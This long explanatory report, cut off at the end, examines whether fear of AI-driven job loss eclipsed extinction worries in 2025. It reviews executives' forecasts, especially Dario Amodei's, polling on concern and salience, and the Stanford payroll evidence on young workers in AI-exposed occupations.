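# Job loss as the public's main AI worry in 2025

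## What do people mean by "AI risk", and what changed in 2025?

"AI risk" is a loose term for the harm that artificial intelligence may do to people and societies. Researchers, campaigners and journalists have applied it to dangers ranging from human extinction to forged photographs. In 2025, the danger that AI would take people's jobs moved to the front of public discussion, above all in the United States. The heads of some large companies predicted that they would need fewer office staff, many new graduates could not find work, and some employers mentioned AI when they cut jobs. These developments encouraged the claim that job loss had become the public's main fear about AI, which is harder to establish than it seems.

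### Four meanings of one phrase

Many campaigners use "AI risk" to mean extinction or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, uses nearly the same definition but adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control.

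Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI's help, such as fraud, blackmail, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, biological weapons. A third group of writers means social harms that already occur, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and the copying of artists' work without permission. Lost work, or job displacement, is the disappearance of existing jobs, or of openings that would have existed, because AI does the work. For example, a law firm that stops hiring trainees because software now reads its documents displaces people without dismissing anyone.

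These meanings overlap, and they don't all classify risks by the same criterion. Catastrophic risk is defined by scale, as the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of control. A pathogen that a terrorist designs with AI is both misuse and a possible catastrophe, while a faked invoice is only misuse. Unemployment falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk however high it goes, though not everyone would draw the line so firmly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that democracy depends on ordinary people having economic leverage, and that mass job loss could take it from them.

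Specialists have also changed which risks they cover. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm arises, into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, which come from the wide use of capable AI across society and include effects on labour markets. The first edition of their review, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For the second edition, they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping those four subjects but keeping jobs.

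### Extinction in the headlines

Two short documents from 2023 did much to link the phrase "AI risk" with extinction. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter became famous for asking whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Job loss was also a concern from the start, as the same series of questions included "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?"

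Ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, presented a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention jobs. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, also listed more immediate risks, including malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment.

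Extinction remained a minor topic in news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an OpenAI model to list and classify the negative effects of AI reported in English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any such effect, about 25.3% mentioned economic harm and 7.24% mentioned existential danger, a category that included extinction, loss of control and AI whose aims conflict with human interests.

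In those figures, one article could count under several headings. Economic harm included unstable financial markets as well as lost jobs, so the share for jobs alone must be smaller. In some categories, more than a third of the model's labels differed from those of human coders. Extinction may also have dominated for a few weeks in the spring of 2023, which an average over almost three years would not show. Still, labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than three to one, and the gap appeared before any of the events of 2025.

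Vague wording may have mattered as much as the counts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news language before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It found that journalists afterwards wrote more often of "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining which ones they meant. Readers could take these phrases to mean whatever seemed most pressing at the time.

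### An older fear

People feared losing their work to machines long before anyone worried about computers escaping control. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) describe how William Lee invented a knitting machine in 1589 and hoped for a patent from Elizabeth I. The queen refused, saying the machine would turn her subjects into beggars.

The best-known number from the last wave of automation fear is Frey and Osborne's estimate that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers. They asked machine learning experts to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, based on descriptions of their tasks. They then trained an algorithm on those judgements and used it to rate the rest of the 702 occupations in the study.

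Many people took the result as a forecast of mass unemployment. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, objected that it "wasn't even a prediction". They wrote that they had estimated what machines could technically do, not how many jobs employers would automate. The confusion was somewhat understandable, since the 2013 paper did refer to the next decade or two. By 2018, other researchers who started from the same method had produced estimates of 14% and 9%.

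The 47% figure was a precursor to what economists now call AI exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. A high score does not show that anyone lost a job, but headlines that quote these percentages tend to leave that out.

### The events of 2025

The year's main events ran roughly from warnings in spring, through an argument about graduates in summer, to layoffs in autumn.

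- April: Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, said he had a "fundamental expectation" that employees would work AI into their jobs, as Process Excellence Network's *Generative AI & AI agents will reduce Amazon's staff* reported.
- April: The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published a report on unemployment among college graduates.
- May: The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike cut 500 jobs, 5% of its workforce, and cited AI's effect on every industry.
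- 28 May: Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.
- 17 June: Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, wrote to employees that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years.
- 2 August: Fortune (2025) carried a warning from the economist Brad DeLong against blaming AI for graduates' difficulties.
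- August: The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) published payroll evidence of falling employment among young workers in occupations with high AI exposure.
- 21 September: Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025), in *Top economists and Jerome Powell agree*, reported that the chair of the Federal Reserve and several economists thought young people's trouble in finding work was real, but looked mainly to causes other than AI.
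- 28 October: Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs.

Within about seven months, warnings about job loss, an old fear, came to include dates, percentages and named employers. Amodei's emphasis changed too. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, and two years later he warned in an interview with a news site about junior jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting. The reporters who interviewed him wrote that few people were paying attention. They exaggerated, since economic harm had already appeared often in the news, but their remark gives some idea of how well-connected journalists in Washington saw the subject before the summer.

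The order of events can also wrongly suggest cause and effect. In *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, Waldron traces most of the stories about struggling graduates to the New York Fed's report and a later one from the consultancy Oxford Economics. The unemployment figures came first, and many commentators then offered AI as the reason. Economists were still debating that explanation at the end of the year.

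Amazon's case is just as ambiguous. Jassy's June message gave people a reason to attribute the October cuts to AI. In the October notice, Beth Galetti, the company's head of human resources, said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy, remove layers of management and shift resources to the company's biggest bets. She added that AI lets companies innovate faster and therefore calls for a leaner organisation, but she did not write that it had taken over the work of the 14,000. Michigan Public's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) instead linked the cuts to Amazon's spending on AI. Cutting staff while paying for data centres is different from replacing them with software, although the difference may matter little to the people who lose their jobs.

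### Concern, salience and mobilisation

Whether these events changed what the public feared depends on what "fear" means. One meaning is concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several polls in which around 60% of people said that the loss of control over AI concerned them. It is easy to tell a pollster this, and the answer doesn't show whether the person had been thinking about the issue before being asked.

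AI does much worse on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think about and vote on. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Listing unemployment separately makes fear of job loss from AI harder to measure. A worker who expects software to take her job may well name unemployment as the problem, and her worry would then count towards the salience of the economy, not of AI.

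Mobilisation means moving people from concern to action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work). It has collected 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. That is a success for an AI petition, but the signatories are a tiny fraction of the people who tell pollsters they are concerned, and signing an online petition takes about the least effort of any form of action. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have produced no mass mobilisation. They have a stake in this conclusion, since they work for organisations that want to mobilise the public and they recommend talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. But the low ranking of AI in their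 survey is consistent with earlier polls.

### Two kinds of policy

The remedies for these fears also differ. Job policy tries to prevent job losses or soften their effects. Under Amodei's "token tax", for example, the government would collect perhaps 3% of the revenue each time a customer pays to use an AI model, and would redistribute it in some way. Catastrophic-risk policy tries to reduce the risk through rules such as required safety tests, incident reports, licences or a pause in development. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a strict version, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

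The token tax would not make a dangerous system safer. It might even work against safety, since a government that gets part of its revenue from AI has a reason to want that revenue to grow. Likewise, testing whether a system can help with biological weapons would not protect paralegals' jobs. Some measures, however, address both concerns. A pause in development, for example, would probably delay both the automation of office work and any loss of control, so a person could support it for either reason alone.

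The first of two questions is whether job loss really was the leading fear about AI in 2025. The answer may depend on how the survey question is worded. A closed-list question names the harms and asks how worrying each one is, so it can prompt people to worry about things they might never mention in their own words if asked an open-ended question.

Fear for jobs could either help or hinder policy on catastrophic AI risk. It might help by giving millions of people a personal reason to want AI developed more slowly and under firmer rules. It might hinder by crowding out concern about catastrophic risk, or political effort to reduce it. Voters who wanted protection from AI might then accept retraining schemes and a tax on AI companies, and legislators might feel they had dealt with the problem.

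## What did company leaders predict about white-collar jobs?

The most quoted job forecast of 2025 came from Dario Amodei, who told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He did not say how likely this was. He also did not define "entry-level" or "white-collar" in the interview, though "white-collar" usually means office and professional work.

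People who retold the forecast soon dropped its limits. A brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes Amodei as predicting the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, not just junior ones, and unemployment of 20%. A year later, The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, found it "ridiculous" that AI would wipe out half of all jobs, which Amodei hadn't predicted either.

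### How many people is 20%?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) gives the figures for July 2025, two months after the interview. The US labour force, meaning everyone with a job or looking for one, was 170.3 million people, of whom 7.2 million, or 4.2%, were out of work. If the labour force stayed the same size, Amodei's range would mean the following.

| Unemployment rate | People out of work | Increase since July 2025 |
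|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (July 2025) | 7.2 million | |
| 10% | 17.0 million | 9.8 million |
| 20% | 34.1 million | 26.8 million |

The unemployment rate doesn't include people who have given up looking for work, so the true loss of work could be larger than these numbers.

The loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs can't easily explain 20% unemployment, the upper end of the forecast. If all the newly unemployed came from those lost jobs, the country would need to start with about 20 million entry-level white-collar jobs to reach 10% unemployment, which is conceivable, but about 54 million to reach 20%. That is a third of all the jobs Americans held in July 2025, and the number would be higher if some of the people who lost junior posts found other work. Unemployment of 20% therefore requires job losses to spread well beyond junior office staff, perhaps to their managers, or to the shops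 and restaurants where the laid-off staff used to spend their pay, and the interview doesn't explain how that would happen.

### From better models to lost jobs

Axios described how "Amodei and others" feared the job losses would happen. AI companies keep improving their models, which match or beat people at more and more tasks. The US government says little for fear of falling behind China or frightening workers, and most workers pay no attention. Then, almost overnight, business leaders see how much they could save. They stop creating new jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and finally give existing jobs to AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, and the public doesn't notice until it is too late.

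The doubtful part of the prediction is that the change would come "almost overnight". Anthropic's own research at the time showed that people mostly used AI to help with their work and only sometimes to do it for them. Amodei expected use to shift towards full automation in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios supported this with its own conversations with scores of chief executives, all of whom were trying to work out when AI could replace staff. Those conversations are good evidence of what employers wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the software would be able to do, or when.

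Amodei also described a scenario in which medicine cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year, and a fifth of people have no job. There would be plenty of money, unlike in an ordinary recession, when output falls along with employment and governments run short. The problem would be getting money to people who no longer earned any.

His remedies began with publicity. "The first step is warn," he said, and he pointed to the Anthropic Economic Index, which publishes data on how people in different occupations use the company's AI model, Claude. Axios also gathered ideas from Anthropic and elsewhere, including teaching workers to use AI in their current jobs, which might slow displacement, and giving members of Congress better briefings. Retraining and taxes on AI companies would come later. Axios wrote that the 3% token tax could eventually raise trillions of dollars. At that rate, raising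 $1 trillion would require about $33 trillion of AI revenue, more than the US economy produced in 2025.

Amodei compared AI to a train that nobody could stop by stepping in front of it, but that people could still steer "10 degrees in a different direction".

### Other executives' predictions

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had made a narrower claim in January 2025, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that could work as a mid-level software engineer within the year. The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee has gone further than Amodei, calling predictions that AI would displace 50% of jobs by 2027 "uncannily accurate", according to *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025).

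Andy Jassy's June memo to Amazon's staff was more careful than the headlines about it. ITPro's *Andy Jassy memo warns staff that Amazon will "need fewer people"* quotes him as expecting fewer people in some of today's jobs and "more people doing other types of jobs". He added that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time" before predicting a smaller corporate workforce within a few years, without giving a number. Soon afterwards, he stressed to CNBC that AI was making jobs "more interesting", as Fortune (2025) reported. But because Jassy decides how many people Amazon employs, his prediction was closer to a plan than a forecast, and he could carry it out whether or not the software was ready.

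Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, made the boldest prediction, telling the Aspen Ideas Festival that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." He included senior as well as junior staff and set no date, and TechSpot noted that he did not elaborate. The fuller quotation in Fortune (2025) shows that he was criticizing American schools for preparing everyone for four-year college. He cited a fall by half in tech companies' hiring of entry-level workers since 2019. That comparison starts three years before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect.

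Reports differ on the views of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Axios presented him as the optimist, quoting his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. TechRadar's *AI will leave a lot of white-collar people behind* also counted OpenAI among the companies that thought the fears were overdone. Yet Platformer, a technology newsletter, credits Altman with the phrase "idle class" for people whom AI leaves permanently unemployed. His lamplighter example doesn't contradict Amodei's view, because even if later generations live very well, that is little help to someone who loses her job in 2027.

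### The case against the forecast

Huang was the most prominent executive to disagree. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. A month later, he said AI would not cause mass job losses unless "the world runs out of ideas", according to *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). His argument seems to be that companies always have more projects than people to work on them, so staff who get more done will take on more of them. This is plausible for a growing technology company, but less convincing for an insurer with a fixed number of claims to process.

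By May 2026, Huang was arguing that the warnings themselves did damage. In *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026), he accuses some chief executives of thinking they know everything and says that talk of an AI apocalypse can create shortages of critical workers, presumably by scaring people away from those careers.

Economists mostly objected to the speed of the predicted job losses. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts the executives' numbers with the steady predictions of established forecasters, but it also quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, saying of AI and jobs that "This may be different". Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and that AI exposure had not risen among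 the unemployed. These findings count against claims that the collapse had already begun, but less against Amodei's prediction, which was about the years ahead.

Some sceptics still wanted the government to prepare. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told Platformer that much of the panic was overblown, but that the United States was badly unprepared for mass unemployment from any cause. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within the next decade. That would be about 16 million jobs, or 1.6 million a year, and unemployment might barely rise if most of the people affected found other work. The total sounds close to Amodei's forecast, but he and Acemoglu disagree mainly about whether workers would have time to move to other work.

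### The forecast in 2026

Amodei changed his wording in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, as Axios reported. "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" is vaguer than "wipe out", since a job can change completely without anyone losing it. He kept the period of one to five years eight months after his first prediction, so the latest date moved from May 2030 to January 2031. Fortune (2026) still reported that he predicted the elimination of 50% of these jobs.

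In the essay, Amodei also made an argument that was missing from the interview. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people with lower levels of skill first, then those with more. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, and people could move to others. If AI can learn the new jobs as quickly as displaced workers can, those workers can no longer rely on moving to other work.

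Amodei sounded more hopeful in May, when he appeared on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and invoked the Jevons paradox (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Amodei applied the idea to office work, arguing that if AI does 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive.

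Whether white-collar workers keep their jobs depends on demand. If each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, the same number of lawyers will have work only if clients bring ten times as many cases. Lower prices would attract some new clients, but perhaps not that many, and not at once. Amodei raised the timing problem himself, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that an economy under that much strain might suffer a "big disruption". He had not withdrawn his earlier warning when he described how things could go well.

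In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI might cause significant, lasting job loss whatever anyone did, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The same month, the company published its Economic Policy Framework. Anthropic (2026) proposes policies for three unemployment scenarios: about 5%, 10% (the low end of Amodei's 2025 forecast), and levels without precedent. At 10%, it would support government rules to slow displacement, as long as they bound every company equally. The company also concedes that "We can't forecast with confidence" where AI will be even a few years from now.

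In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, took a much calmer view in a long essay on X, based on 18 months of the company's research. That research included *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which measures an occupation's exposure partly by what people use AI for, and not only by what it could do in theory. McCrory wrote that he did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. In occupations where Claude could automate many tasks, unemployment had not risen compared with other occupations. "I don’t expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory added, "at least not because of AI."

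McCrory's explanation was that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", meaning it is very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. He found no occupation in the US government's catalogue in which Claude handled every task. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay, adds that people who had used Claude for at least six months got better results from it. McCrory argued that the user's experience would not matter if the AI could do the work alone.

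That evidence is weaker than it looks. People who get poor results from Claude may give up before six months, which would make the remaining users look more skilled. Employers can also cut staff before AI can do every task in a job. If it does 60% of the work in a team of ten, four people might be able to do the rest. And comparing unemployment by occupation misses graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation. They are the people Amodei was most worried about, and McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened.

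Lichtenberg went a bit too far in concluding that the data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original scenario. McCrory's prediction ran only to July 2027, while Amodei's original period ends in 2030, so both could be right. McCrory also allowed that things could change quickly if AI began to automate innovation itself.

Warnings about large job losses continued. In September, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) described three scenarios from Anthropic for American employment. The loss in the headline, one in five white-collar jobs within four years, is as large as losing half of entry-level jobs if entry-level posts make up 40% of white-collar jobs. In December, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* reported Amodei's view that the danger to jobs might limit how fast the United States deploys AI, though he opposed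 a pause by the US industry alone.

### A warning or an advertisement?

Amodei told Axios that AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Many critics saw his warning as a sales pitch. He gave the interview after a day on stage praising what his company's products could do, and warning workers that software can replace them also advertises that software to their employers. Companies can charge far more for software that replaces an employee than for software that only helps one. A commentary in Machine Learning Times argues that the big technology companies use talk of catastrophe to attract capital and justify their spending.

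Huang suspected a different motive. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning* quotes him as saying Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", which implies that Amodei is using fear to keep competitors out. Anthropic replied that Huang was attributing to Amodei things he hadn't said. Huang has a financial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI and would lose business if governments slowed them down.

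Private records would be better evidence of whether Amodei believes his forecast than whether it comes true, because people often sincerely believe forecasts that turn out wrong and sometimes make accurate ones just to sell something. If Anthropic's hiring plans and statements to investors are based on the same job losses he describes in public, he probably believes in them. A share prospectus would be especially useful because investors can sue over misleading claims in it.

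Amodei was most hopeful alongside a banker at a finance industry event, and gloomier a month later in an essay about government policy. New labour data cannot explain the difference, because unemployment stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). He seems to have adjusted his message to his audience, although he expressed the same worry about speed both times.

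Timing is also a problem for the simple theory that predictions of mass unemployment were advertising. If such predictions attracted investors, executives had reason to make more of them as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites a Business Insider report that Amodei, Altman and other executives had begun to talk less about disruption and more about sharing the gains during that period.

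Amodei has also argued for taxes on his own company, which he said was not in his economic interest, although the proposal costs the company nothing until a legislature passes it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as his essay, commits $350 million to research on economic policy and a fellowship programme. That is a substantial sum, but spending it also earns the company goodwill. McCrory's essay is harder to explain as advertising, since a company that wanted to sell replacements for workers would not publicise the finding that its product can't fully do any job. On balance, the record fits a sincere belief, expressed with the audience in mind, better than it fits pure marketing.

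### What can already be checked

The fastest version of the forecast has failed, as unemployment was still far below 10% one year after the interview. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 4.6% in November 2025, and the rate was down to 4.0% a year later. Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the latest fall happened because people were leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. But even if all of that million counted as unemployed, the rate would still be below 5%. For the rate to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by roughly ten million in three and a half years.

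AI did improve as Amodei expected. He wrote in his June essay that models that could hardly program four years earlier now wrote most of the leading AI companies' code. The government, however, did not stay silent. By June 2026, President Trump was planning to meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026). The sudden replacement of workers that Amodei expected to follow better AI has not appeared in the unemployment rate.

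Amodei's claim about half of entry-level jobs is much harder to test than his claim about unemployment. "Entry-level" has no agreed definition, so there is no starting number, and a job that an employer never creates doesn't appear in any count of losses. Payroll records of young workers in occupations exposed to AI are the closest measure, but they can't show by themselves why a company stopped hiring. The unemployment claim is also hard to test, because a recession could push the rate to 10% without AI. A rate of 5% in May 2030 wouldn't disprove the claim either, because Amodei said only that the rise "could" happen.

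## How much of the weak hiring of graduates was due to AI?

AI probably explains part of the trouble American graduates have had finding office jobs, and a larger part since 2024 than before, but nobody has measured how large. The best evidence is payroll records showing that employers have hired fewer young people for the kinds of work AI does well. But those kinds of work have other things in common that might explain the drop, such as being easy to do from home, and economists using other data have found smaller effects or none.

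### The graduate job market

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was 5.8% in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 2.7% for graduates of all ages, according to Fox Business' *Recent graduates facing 'deteriorated' labor market as unemployment reaches highest level*. The New York Fed reported that the rate for recent graduates averaged 5.3% in the third quarter and about 5.7% in the fourth. In March 2026 it was 5.6%, up from 3.6% in March 2019, before the pandemic (New York Fed, 2026).

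At the end of 2025, 42.5% of recent graduates were underemployed, meaning they held jobs that don't usually require a degree. The share had fallen only slightly, to 41.5%, by the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Underemployment was at least as high in 2020, so rates this bad are not unique to the age of AI.

Young graduates are still less likely to be unemployed than people of the same age without a degree, whose unemployment rate was 7.2%, according to JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*. However, the gap between workers with and without degrees is the narrowest since the late 1970s, partly because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Waldron notes that the share of young non-graduates who had a job or were looking for one fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points for graduates.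 The non-graduates' unemployment rate therefore makes their situation seem better than it is. This doesn't explain why unemployment rose among graduates themselves.

Graduate unemployment was also no higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, although AI had improved a great deal in between. If AI were the main cause of the weak hiring, the rate should probably have risen. But a graduate who can't find work as an analyst may take a job in a café, and then she doesn't count as unemployed.

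### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to see which jobs young people are missing out on. ADP handles pay for firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. The three economists published their first results in August 2025, and the 2026 paper is the latest revision. Its title compares young workers to the canaries that once warned miners of gas.

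The researchers kept only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because a company's switch to ADP would otherwise look like a burst of hiring. That left 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) counted 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 among them. The government's monthly household survey reaches only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track a group as narrow as 23-year-old accountants.

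Next, they gave each occupation an AI exposure score. Most of the scores came from a study in which GPT-4 rated how susceptible each occupation's tasks were to automation by language models. They then sorted the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers and customer service agents have high scores, and health aides have low ones.

Then they counted the workers in each group month by month, separately for each age band. A 24-year-old programmer and a 45-year-old programmer work in the same industry and face the same economy, so if jobs become scarce only for the younger one, a general slump in programming is not enough to explain it. By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers kept growing. Among health aides, employment grew faster for younger workers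 than for older ones.

Employers were not dismissing more young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the gap must come from hiring. Similarly, SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's effects mainly in merged roles and in jobs that employers avoid filling.

Two further results suggest that AI played a part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the AI from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed over whole tasks, but the researchers found no such pattern where AI was mostly an aid. The decline was also steepest in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce. Neither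 result is conclusive. Claude's users are only some of the people who use AI at work, Claude classified the conversations, and states that adopt AI early may well have more technology firms and remote work.

### 13%, 16% and 19%

The researchers changed their measure before publishing the last of this study's three headline numbers, but journalists have quoted the numbers as though they all used the same measure.

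| Published | Data up to | Shortfall for exposed workers aged 22–25 | Adjusted for shocks to each firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Yes |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Yes |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | No |
| August 2026, recalculated | July 2025 | 15% | No |

The adjustment is meant to separate the effect of AI from a firm's general troubles. Suppose a bank loses business and halves its hiring in every department. If banks employ many young people in exposed jobs, the raw data will show employment in those jobs falling, although AI had nothing to do with it. The researchers therefore allowed for a separate shock to each firm in each month, which removes any change that affects all of a firm's jobs equally. This leaves differences within the firm, such as whether the bank cut back on junior analysts more than on junior maintenance staff. The adjustment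 can't remove a shock that hits only the exposed jobs, such as a bank's decision that it had hired too many programmers in 2021.

For the August 2026 version, the researchers switched to a simple comparison of growth rates because it "requires no modeling choices". On that measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in about a year. The 13% figure comes from a different method, so comparing it with 19% exaggerates the growth.

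Meanwhile, the adjusted estimate became less secure. The researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones, then reran the adjusted calculation with their August 2025 filters. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, the decline shrank from about 11% to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant, but in the next most exposed fifth it grew from about 10% to 12% and remained significant. An effect of AI should presumably be largest where exposure is highest, so this result fits the AI explanation poorly. The paper reports it only in an appendix, while the abstract gives the 19% figure.

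### What the 19% means

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups therefore ended the period about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Only 110 of those 210 missing jobs are an actual decline, and the other 100 are growth that did not happen. So even if AI caused the entire gap, it would not have destroyed 19% of these jobs. The decline can also affect the benchmark. If a young woman becomes a nursing aide because nobody would hire her as an analyst, employment is lower in the exposed group and higher in the other, so the gap widens twice even though she was never out of work.

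In November 2022, about 57% of the workers in this age band had exposed jobs. Employment in those jobs then fell by 11%, which took about 6 percentage points off the band's total employment, while 10% growth in the other jobs added back about 4. The total therefore fell by only about 2%, but employment grew in every older age group in the sample. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations.

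The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the August revision, says that the data alone can't establish how much of the gap came from AI, and that the researchers don't regard any single study, including their own, as definitive. It gives three reasons for caution: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

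### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

To test other explanations, the researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. They then checked how much that gap shrank when they compared occupations that were similar in some other way.

| Occupations made comparable in | Gap in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
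|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Yes |
| Remote work | 15.2 | Yes |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | Weakly |
| All three | 8.0 | No |

Higher interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. Economists at Google made this argument soon after the first version appeared, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap barely changes when the researchers adjust for that sensitivity. It also kept widening after rates had peaked. The researchers acknowledge that their sensitivity scores come from interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries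 that make goods. The scores may therefore miss how expensive borrowing affected software companies and consultancies in 2022.

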